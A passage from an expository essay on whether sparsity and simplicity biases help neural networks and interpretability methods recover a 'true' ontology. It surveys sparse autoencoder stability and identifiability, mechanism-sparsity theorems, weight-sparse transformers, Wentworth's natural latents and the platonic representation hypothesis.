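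Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure to guide the choice of L0. It gave the correct value in toy models, and in language models it matched the value at which SAE items best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active items. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting error against sparsity, as if any point on the curve were a legitimate choice. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, a sparser dictionary with the same error may be a worse account of the network.

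### What each encoder can detect

An SAE's encoder adds assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the space of activations. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each dictionary item is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can correspond to a single concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK items compete with one another, which gives them more flexible regions bounded by angles, but the fixed k suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Real concepts seem to need different numbers. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, while one dimension can be enough for whether a statement is true.

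*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when concepts violate these assumptions. In one experiment, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs detected a cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1) if a straight line could separate it from the rest. Their scores stayed below about 0.5 for a cluster that no line could separate. In another experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space each varied along between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variation only if k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

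Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE. Its items respond to inputs near learned points, and the number of active items can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first experiment. It also had the most specific items for all ten classes of photograph when they applied it to the activations of DINOv2, an image model.

SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and the clusters suited that assumption. The experiments also used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be about tennis and London at once. A method that looks for clusters might give that combination its own feature. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim to have found the best SAE. They compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' theorem on disentanglement, since both require the method's bias to match the structure of the data. A designer who doesn't know how a network arranges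 its concepts can't be sure which encoder to use.

### Larger dictionaries

One hope was that a large enough SAE would find a network's canonical units, which Leask and colleagues define as units that are unique, complete and atomic, meaning they don't divide into smaller ones. They tested completeness by "stitching" SAEs: they added an item from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the item carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information and was now counting it twice.

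In a comparison of two SAEs for GPT-2, one with 768 items and one with 1,536, the larger had 657 items with no close match in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such items to the smaller SAE generally reduced its reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Other items in larger SAEs each resembled several items in smaller ones, which suggested that they were combinations of those items.

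Leask and colleagues explain why a larger dictionary might contain combinations of features. Suppose each input shows a single circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. A dictionary with six items, one per shape and one per colour, needs two active items for each input. A dictionary with nine items, one per combination such as "blue square", needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine-item dictionary, even if shape and colour vary independently.

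To test whether the directions in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are combinations of simpler ones, researchers trained a second, smaller SAE on them. The first SAE had 49,152 directions, and the second, called a "meta-SAE", had 2,304. The meta-SAE described each original direction as a sum of about four of its own. For example, it split the direction for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

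This is good evidence that many items have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't also use the whole item as a unit. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. A model that knows facts specific to Einstein needs something that distinguishes him from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE also has a sparsity constraint, so its own items need not be atomic.

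### Different random seeds

Uniqueness is easier to test, because researchers can train the same SAE twice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the items of the two dictionaries one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

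SAEs with 131,000 items, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their items. SAEs with about 33,000 items, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the items in one dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared items had clear meanings, so a single SAE misses meaningful items that another would have found. A researcher who treated one dictionary as the model's ontology would therefore have arrived at a substantially different ontology with a new seed.

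Larger dictionaries and more active items reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Low overlap doesn't prove that there are no true features. If a network has millions of them, two dictionaries might each contain a different selection. The SAE's loss also has many local minima, so two runs can learn different dictionaries even if a single best one exists.

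### Unstable items in stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the items that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 items. About 52% of items were stable, meaning that a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning that a similar direction appeared in at most 5%. Unstable items were active less than half as often as stable ones and usually responded to details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable items damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable items to make up for their lower activity.

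The unstable items in different runs also occupied much the same subspace. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. They recovered the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, though they still found the plane. The ambiguity is like that of the disc's size and brightness, where the data determined the pair but not the axes. An SAE would have trouble with the Bloch Walk's disc of belief states for the same reason.

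Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation probably doesn't cover every unstable item. The shared subspace is also large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so finding it again is less informative than finding a plane again would be. Stability also depends on the choice of penalty. With about 62 active items per input, an L1 SAE had almost no unstable items but explained only 83% of the variance in the activations. A TopK SAE with 64 active items explained 89%, and 10% of its items were unstable.

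One control experiment supports using stability as a test. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few items were stable, but an automatic labelling system still found plausible descriptions for many of the items. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that an item corresponds to anything the network learned.

### Designs that give the same answer twice

Even a perfectly stable dictionary may not give a stable description of each input. In the nine-item dictionary, suppose every direction is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. If an input now contains two objects, then

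blue square + red circle = blue circle + red square

because each side is the sum of the same two colours and two shapes. Two SAEs could have identical dictionaries and still disagree about which objects are present.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore require both the dictionary and the strengths to match across runs, except for the order and sign of the items. They prove that the match is nearly exact if the reconstruction error is small, the items occur in varied enough combinations, and the items active in any two inputs, taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions. To get closer to these conditions, they allowed negative strengths, penalized overlapping directions, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

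The table shows how similar the sets of active items were in two runs. The score is the number of items active in both, divided by the number active in at least one.

| Design | Artificial data | Pythia 160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

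With all three changes, the SAE was almost perfectly repeatable on data generated from a sparse dictionary. On real activations, it was less repeatable than the ordinary TopK design, although it reconstructed them better. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. It is also possible that real activations are not sums of a few fixed directions, in which case better training wouldn't be enough.

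### Stating the assumptions

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats an SAE as a claim about how concepts generate activations. The claim restricts both the distributions the concepts can have and the rules that can turn them into activations. Any change of variables that satisfies both restrictions remains possible. In linear independent component analysis, for example, requiring a linear rule and independent, non-Gaussian concepts leaves only changes of order and scale.

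The framework gives a classic guarantee for SAEs when the rule is linear and at most s concepts are present at once. The data then determine the directions, apart from their order and scale, if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The nine-item dictionary fails this condition for s = 2 because the equation above connects four of its directions. Ordinary SAEs don't enforce this condition, so they don't have the guarantee, but researchers can check whether a trained dictionary meets the condition.

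The theorem also assumes that every combination of up to s concepts can occur. That excludes the example in which B never occurs without A, and it would also exclude "short" and "starts with S". The framework shows which assumption fails in these cases, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model's concepts will satisfy that assumption.

### Evidence for atomic features

The guarantee compares dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, so we can't use it to choose between six items and nine. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a result that does compare different sizes. It assumes that activations are sums of at most K "atomic" features, that these features occur in every combination, and that their strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K active items, and a dictionary with fewer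 items than there are atomic features must use at least 2K active items for some inputs.

Free variation in strength rules out "blue square". If an input can be strongly blue and only slightly square, one item with one strength can't describe it. Similarly, someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might use a single word for both, but would need a clumsy correction to describe a tree in a field. However, the theorem concerns the largest number of items that any input needs, while an L1 penalty acts on the average, so an SAE with such a penalty could still add an item for a common combination.

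Peng and colleagues also prove that, with suitable sparsity, larger SAEs should recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the items in SAEs with 4,000 items had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000 items. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their items. Of the directions of greatest variance, which a simpler method finds, usually none matched, and never more than 15% did.

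They also tested hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. The two largest dictionaries were best at recovering both broad and narrow categories, and some broad items that had disappeared at intermediate sizes came back, contrary to the expectation that larger dictionaries only become more fragmented. Absorption may still be present, because an item can count as recovered even if it misses some cases. For example, the "starts with S" item scored 0.81 even though it missed "short".

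The results of Peng and colleagues and of Paulo and Belrose are compatible if SAEs agree on common features and disagree on many rare ones, as Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of stable and unstable features also suggests. If so, sparsity reliably finds part of a dictionary, provided that researchers set the amount of sparsity well. But common patterns in the text might lead SAEs to learn similar features whether or not the language model computes with them.

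### Requirements for recovering an ontology

A dictionary can be useful without being the network's ontology. To find legal text, for example, someone only needs an item that responds to most of it. But an item is part of the ontology only if it draws the same distinction as the network, including in cases such as "short" where a simpler label would fail.

The same variables should also reappear when researchers change the seed, the size of the dictionary or the type of encoder. Sometimes only a plane or a larger subspace reappears. The network may then have a variable with several dimensions and no preferred axes. If so, describing the subspace as a single variable recovers more of the ontology than listing arbitrary directions within it.

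The variables must also account for what the network does. Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions. The largest dictionary, with 98,304 items, avoided 98% of the damage caused by setting the activations to zero, and the smallest avoided 91.5%. The remaining 2% could include many rare distinctions, so low average damage doesn't prove that a dictionary is complete.

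Researchers have to alter a variable to show that the network uses it, as with quantities found by linear probes. Chanin and colleagues' test on "short" provides this kind of evidence, but only for one concept at one layer.

An ontology includes relations as well as variables, but an SAE provides only the variables. A dictionary with items for a planet's position and the force on it would not contain the law that connects them. To find that law, researchers would have to trace how the items at one layer determine those at the next.

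## Sparse connections and sparse causal mechanisms

An SAE limits how many features are active at once, but it does not limit how many other features each one depends on. A network could have 50 active features on each word while each depends on thousands of features in the previous layer. The reverse can also happen. In a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, every object always has a position, so no variable is inactive, but the robot's remote control directly affects only the robot's position. A preference for few links directly favors ontologies with fewer relations.

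### Why the world might have few direct links

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, proposed giving a network two levels of representation. The first is a large store of information about the present situation, and the second is a few items that an attention mechanism picks from that store. Those items should be enough to make a true or useful statement. For example, it may be easy to predict whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table but impossible to predict where each block will land. Bengio left open how to train the attention mechanism. Rewarding it only for accurate predictions would lead it to pick trivially predictable things.

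*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) turns this into a claim about probabilities, that a sparse factor graph can represent how high-level concepts vary together. A factor graph writes the joint probability of many variables as a product of factors, each of which involves only some of them. Suppose 20 yes-or-no variables form a chain, with a factor for each pair of neighbours:

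p(x₁, …, x₂₀) ∝ φ₁(x₁, x₂) φ₂(x₂, x₃) … φ₁₉(x₁₉, x₂₀)

Each factor is a table with four entries, so the whole graph needs 76 numbers, while a single table for all 20 variables would need more than a million. The paper claims this sparsity only for knowledge that people can easily put into words, and suggests that evolution may have favoured it because working memory is small. If so, the sparsity partly reflects the limits of human minds.

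A variable's mechanism is the rule that determines it from its direct causes. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, as stated in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), is that small changes in the data usually don't affect all the mechanisms at once.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and people carry umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Then the climate changes and it rains on 60% of days. A model in which rain causes umbrellas has three numbers, and only the chance of rain changes. A model with the arrow reversed also has three numbers, and all of them change:

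| Number in the reversed model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an umbrella | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Chance of rain, given an umbrella | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Chance of rain, given no umbrella | 0.05 | 0.14 |

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this a main argument for the efficiency of causal models, because a learner has to update only part of the model after a change. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) used the hypothesis to score possible causal graphs and proved that their method finds the whole graph with high probability if the hypothesis holds. Like Richens and Everitt's theorem, the method takes the variables as given.

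### A theorem that recovers the variables

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, showed that a preference for few links can sometimes recover the variables too. In their example, a learner sees images of the tree, the robot and the ball, along with the commands from the remote control. An unknown function f turns the objects' positions zₜ into the image xₜ, with some added noise:

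xₜ = f(zₜ) + noise

Each position at time t depends on some of the earlier positions and commands. The tree's position depends only on its own past. The robot's depends on its own past, the command and the tree, which it can run into. The ball's depends on its own past, the robot and the tree. Positions at the same moment do not affect each other directly.

The learner has to find f, the rules of motion and a graph Ĝ of the links. It minimises

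(misfit to the data) + α_z × (links from earlier variables) + α_a × (links from actions)

where α_z and α_a set the price of a link. To use this count in gradient descent, Lachapelle and colleagues treat each link as a switch and learn the probability that it is on.

The theorem assumes that the learned model reproduces the distribution of the data exactly and has no more links than the true one. The true mechanisms must also vary enough, which rules out many simple linear ones. Finally, each variable must be distinguishable by its links in the graph. For each variable i, no other variable can influence everything i influences and also respond to every variable and action that i responds to. Under these conditions, the learner recovers the true graph and the true variables, apart from their order and a separate rescaling of each one.

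The graph satisfies the last condition whenever every variable depends on its own past and no two variables influence each other in both directions. The graph doesn't have to be very sparse. If ten variables are in a fixed order, and each depends on itself and every variable before it, the graph satisfies the condition with 55 of the 100 possible links.

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to graphs that fail this condition and shows which variables stay mixed. Suppose the robot starts to follow the ball. The robot and the ball now influence each other, and their positions depend on the same earlier positions. A learner that relies on those links can still separate the tree from the other two objects, but its other two variables may each mix the robot's position with the ball's.

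### Two robots

Suppose two robots have positions r and s, and each has its own remote control. The commands are a and c:

rₜ = rₜ₋₁ + a + noise

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + c + noise

The noise terms are independent Gaussians with the same spread. This description has four links because each position depends on its own past and on one command.

Now mix the positions as we mixed the disc's size and brightness, with u = (r + s)/√2 and w = (r − s)/√2. The rules become

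uₜ = uₜ₋₁ + (a + c)/√2 + noise

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (a − c)/√2 + noise

The new noise terms are also independent and equally spread, so both descriptions fit the data equally well. But u and w each depend on both commands, which makes six links, so any penalty on the action links rules out the mixture. This result depends on the controls, as it did with the dials on the disc machine. A remote with one lever for u and another for w would reverse it.

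### Two rooms

Dense dependencies can make the penalty favour the mixture. Let h₁ and h₂ be how much warmer two neighbouring rooms are than the air outside. Heat leaks through the wall between them, so each temperature depends on both:

h₁ at the next step = 0.7 h₁ + 0.2 h₂ + noise

h₂ at the next step = 0.2 h₁ + 0.7 h₂ + noise

If u and w are again the scaled sum and difference, the next u is 0.9u plus noise and the next w is 0.5w plus noise, so u and w no longer affect each other. A heater in one room affects one of the original variables but both u and w.

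| Links | Room temperatures | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Between time steps | 4 | 2 |
| From each heater | 1 | 2 |
| Total with no heater | 4 | 2 |
| Total with one heater | 5 | 4 |
| Total with a heater in each room | 6 | 6 |

If the penalty counts every link equally, it selects the sum and difference of the room temperatures unless both rooms have heaters, in which case they tie with the individual temperatures. Lachapelle and colleagues give a more general example, in which rotating the variables of a dense linear system removes all the links between them. The two-room example doesn't contradict their theorem, which doesn't apply here because the rooms influence each other in both directions and the rules are too simple.

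With a heater in each room, a designer could still recover the room temperatures by penalizing only the links from heaters, but would have to know which links are sparse. The sum and difference of the temperatures also work well for predicting how the house cools. They become awkward when someone opens a window in one room, because this changes the mechanisms for both the sum and the difference. If the variables are the room temperatures, it changes only one mechanism.

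### Links in an orbit

Kepler's description of an orbit also has fewer links than Newton's, although each has four variables, so a penalty on links would favour Kepler's. In Newton's description, each coordinate of the planet's position depends on itself and on one coordinate of its velocity. Each coordinate of the velocity depends on itself and on both coordinates of the position, because the force varies with distance from the sun. That makes 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10 links. In Kepler's description, the size, eccentricity and direction of the ellipse each depend only on themselves. The planet's angle depends on itself, the size and the eccentricity. That makes 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 links.

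The count changes if the planet is replaced by a spacecraft with one thruster for each axis, and the learner observes when each one fires. In Newton's description, each thruster changes one coordinate of the velocity, which brings the total to 12 links. In Kepler's, firing either thruster generally changes all four numbers by amounts that depend on all four. This raises the total to 16 + 8 = 24, so the penalty now favours Newton's description. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these noiseless orbits, but the count shows how a sparsity penalty can select different ontologies for the same object, depending on what interferes with it.

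*Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) similarly says that sparse links between variables are very uncommon in dynamical systems in general, because each equation usually involves almost every variable. It instead uses sparse links from interventions to variables.

### Tests of mechanism sparsity

Much of the work from 2026 extends the theory or uses simulated systems. *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* uses data generated from a pendulum, a predator-prey model, and the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) allows the graph to change with the state, as when a robot affects a ball only on contact. It proves that, in some settings, sparse mechanisms are enough to separate a system's parameters using only its trajectories. *CausalWAM* (2026) applies the idea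 to the links from latent variables to an agent's actions. Its theorem also requires the learned model to have no more links than the true one.

In Lachapelle and colleagues' 2021 experiments, a random neural network turned ten latent variables into observations. Most competing methods recovered only linear mixtures of the variables. The right sparsity penalty separated them considerably better. It also helped in most tests that broke the theorem's assumptions, though by less.

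*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) tests the idea on real biological data, using a model in which each intervention on a cell shifts only a few latent variables. Lachapelle and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that sparse mechanisms help a model adapt faster to interventions it has not seen. But nobody knows the true latent variables of a cell, so faster adaptation shows that the learned variables are useful, not that they are the right ones.

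*The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2016) compared two models of how people organize their concepts of animals. Both learned from a table of animals and their features. One started with a list of possible structures, such as trees, rings and grids. The other could connect the animals in any way but was penalized for each link. They learned similar structures, so in this case a general preference for few links could largely replace a list written by people.

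### Transformers with few nonzero weights

Researchers can also make the connections inside a language model sparse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They allowed all weights to be nonzero at first, then steadily reduced the number allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also made the activations sparse, but only mildly, with about 1 in 4 nonzero.

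The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another was to decide whether a variable held a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, made up of nodes such as individual neurons and the nonzero weights between them, that could reach a target loss while freezing every node outside the circuit at its average activation.

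The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, so the model depended on them. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 weights. One neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the output of the second to the end of the string.

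The 16-fold difference partly reflects how Gao and colleagues measure circuit size. A dense model may represent quotation marks as one direction spread over hundreds of neurons. Its circuit would then be large even if the computation were just as simple when described in terms of that direction. The comparison is good evidence that sparse weights align variables with neurons, but weaker evidence that dense models use more complicated variables.

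### A readable circuit with the wrong variable

In another task, the model had to close either a flat list with one bracket or a nested list with two. Its circuit detected opening brackets, averaged the result over all the tokens so far, and checked whether the average was high enough to indicate a nested list. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20.

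Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. It also treated a flat list as nested when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. Dense models of similar ability made mistakes on long lists too, so sparsity didn't cause that weakness.

The researchers could find this fault by inspecting the circuit because it was readable. But sparsity had not led the model to the right variable, nesting depth, which is a count. The model instead used a shortcut, an average that usually gave the same answer on its training data.

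### Scale and cost

For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce the computation needed, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

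They therefore tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one, together with maps that translated activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models can share some variables, though training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one.

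A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. Each interpretable weight describes a relation between two variables. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies models with about 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. In the sparsest, 90% of the weights are zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero weights. These models are large for this line of work, but far denser than a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

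### The long tail

Natural data may have no graph that is both small and exact. A few objects and laws account for most of what happens in a video of a bouncing ball, but the rest depends on countless details, such as the texture of the ground. Language models' loss also tends to fall smoothly as the models grow, which suggests there is always more detail to learn. The true graph might have a few variables with very many links and a long tail of variables with only a few.

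A penalty on links would remove much of this tail, because it removes any link that improves the fit by less than the penalty for keeping it. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem only by assuming a perfect fit. Weight-sparse transformers predict worse, as we would expect if the tail matters, but this may also come from poor training, since many of their neurons stop responding to any input.

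One reply is that a large graph can still be sparse at every level of a hierarchy. Suppose a scene has ten objects, each with ten parts, and the division into tens continues for two more levels. The graph has 11,111 variables, including the scene itself, and 11,110 links out of nearly 62 million possible pairs. No variable has more than 11 links. A learner can stop after two levels with a usable description of 110 links, or continue if it needs the details.

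This works only if the details affect the rest of the scene mainly through the objects they belong to. If a small detail has large effects elsewhere, as when a pebble deflects the ball, the hierarchy needs links that cut across its levels, and nobody can say in advance how many.

A model could also use sparse links for some of its knowledge and dense ones for the rest. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* claims sparsity only for knowledge that people can express in language, so the processing of raw images could remain dense. Gao and colleagues similarly gave their transformers a dense table of how often each token follows another, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store those frequencies. The table improved the models' predictions, and it is easy to read despite its size because every entry has the same simple meaning.

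## Whether the world has a preferred ontology

Simplicity or sparsity can lead a learner to the right ontology only if there is one. The argument that there is one assumes that the world has structure many different learners would find useful, and that learners with different designs and training converge on this structure. If both assumptions are true, the right ontology doesn't depend on the learner, and a bias toward simple or sparse representations could bring a learner closer to it.

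Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, one version of this view, holds that the structure of the world leads a wide variety of minds to roughly the same high-level concepts. One piece of evidence is that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have a short list of likely meanings. But babies and their parents have similar brains, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of mind.

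### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell define a type of variable that different learners should be able to share. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as two parts of a photograph. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common, so once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. The colour of a bicycle satisfies redundancy for small patches of its frame, because any patch shows the colour. It fails mediation if the patches also share something else, such as the lighting.

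### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a bag contains some coins that land heads 30% of the time and others that land heads 70% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of 100. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches and Λ the coin's bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds almost exactly, because we can infer the bias from whether most flips in either batch alone were heads, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of error.

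The case is more complicated if the bias can be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Mediation still holds exactly, but even a batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias only to within about 0.016. Wentworth and Lorell measure failures of redundancy by the number of bits still needed to specify Λ after one observation. No batch can determine every digit of the exact bias, so we have to round it.

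If we round the bias down to one decimal place, specifying it takes 3.3 bits, and one batch leaves roughly 0.3 of them unknown. But rounding weakens mediation. For example, both batches can indicate that the bias is nearer 0.61 than 0.69, but the rounded value is 0.6 either way. The rounded bias leaves unexplained about one of the roughly 3.9 bits the batches share. Finer rounding would explain more of this shared information but would make the rounded bias harder to infer from one batch. The bias is therefore only approximately a natural latent.

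### Two agents with different latents

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different latent variables, and each agent's latents satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever latents he uses.

In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed. Alice's latent can still be computed from either one, and the two results always agree. Since the results are also independent, they can always agree only if they are constant, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's.

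No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use a copy of X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, and he could use a copy of X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also covers small errors in mediation and redundancy. For the coin with an unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell consider whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. The second 1,000 flips determine the answer to within 0.058 bits on average. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

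Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and Bob's latents must explain all of the dependence between them. A trained network need not contain any variable that does this. The theorem also doesn't determine how to split a latent into separate variables. If X₁ and X₂ are two clear photographs of the same disc, its size and brightness together can form a natural latent, but so can u₁ and u₂, because each pair determines the other. The choice of observations can single out a variable, though. If X₁ comes from a touch sensor instead, size is the only one of these quantities that both observations reveal.

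A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains at least as much information. A preference for parsimony therefore favors natural latents over other mediators. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, but they don't prove that training finds them.

### Observations without a natural latent

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one must be a fact that you can determine with certainty from either observation alone, and it must account for everything the two observations have in common. A person's height and weight are related, but you can rarely determine any interesting fact about one from the other with certainty.

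In the process where a 1 is always followed by a 0, however, Alice can explain the connection between past and future by the last symbol, which gives the causal state. Bob can explain it equally well by the next symbol, treating it as a latent from which both the past and the rest of the future follow. Neither symbol always determines the other, since both a 0 and a 1 can come before or after a 0. Alice and Bob agree on every prediction, and both have compact latents, but neither can compute the other's latent from their own.

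### Reasons from the environment and from minds

The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in a closed box. Two separate regions of the gas give nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and their molecules are otherwise almost independent. Wentworth argues in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* that even a superintelligence with imperfect instruments would have to track the gas's total energy and a few similar quantities. Collisions magnify any error in the measured positions and velocities, so predictions of individual molecules soon become useless. The total energy is conserved, so its error does not grow.

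Most quantities can't be predicted from partial information. For a randomly chosen yes-or-no function of a million bits, someone who knows all but 50 of the bits can predict the output barely better than by tossing a coin. A learner that can't measure everything can therefore predict only the unusual quantities that don't depend on every detail.

A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that conservation alone doesn't make a quantity a natural latent. Suppose a toy world is a row of coins, and its laws flip some of them at every step, but always an even number. The parity of the number of heads (whether it is odd or even) never changes. Someone who sees all the coins but one can't tell the parity, so it fails redundancy when the observations are different parts of the row. For an observer who sees every coin, parity can still be a natural latent between the whole row now and the whole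 row much later, because either one reveals it and repeated flipping erases all other information about the starting row.

*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* separates arguments based on the structure of the environment, such as Wentworth's argument about the gas, from arguments based on the structure of minds. A mind-based argument would show that many architectures, training methods and goals lead to equivalent internal representations. Wentworth suggests that most weight settings with a low loss might give a network similar interfaces between its parts, but warns that this might be false. One commenter doubted that such interfaces would match human concepts, because people divide up a situation differently in different contexts. The theorem about Alice and Bob belongs to a third category, guarantees of translation. Ideally, in Wentworth's view, all three approaches would select the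 same ontology.

Agreement between networks would be good evidence for a preferred ontology only if the environment caused it. Networks could also agree because they share quirks.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained on different data with different objectives are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. This is the best-known claim that networks converge. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall.

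Huh and colleagues compared networks by which inputs each one represents as similar, because activations with different numbers of coordinates and different meanings can't be compared directly. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed closest to the picture and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to the caption. The score is the average share of the ten pairs that appear in both lists, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

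Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more. But the highest similarity score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

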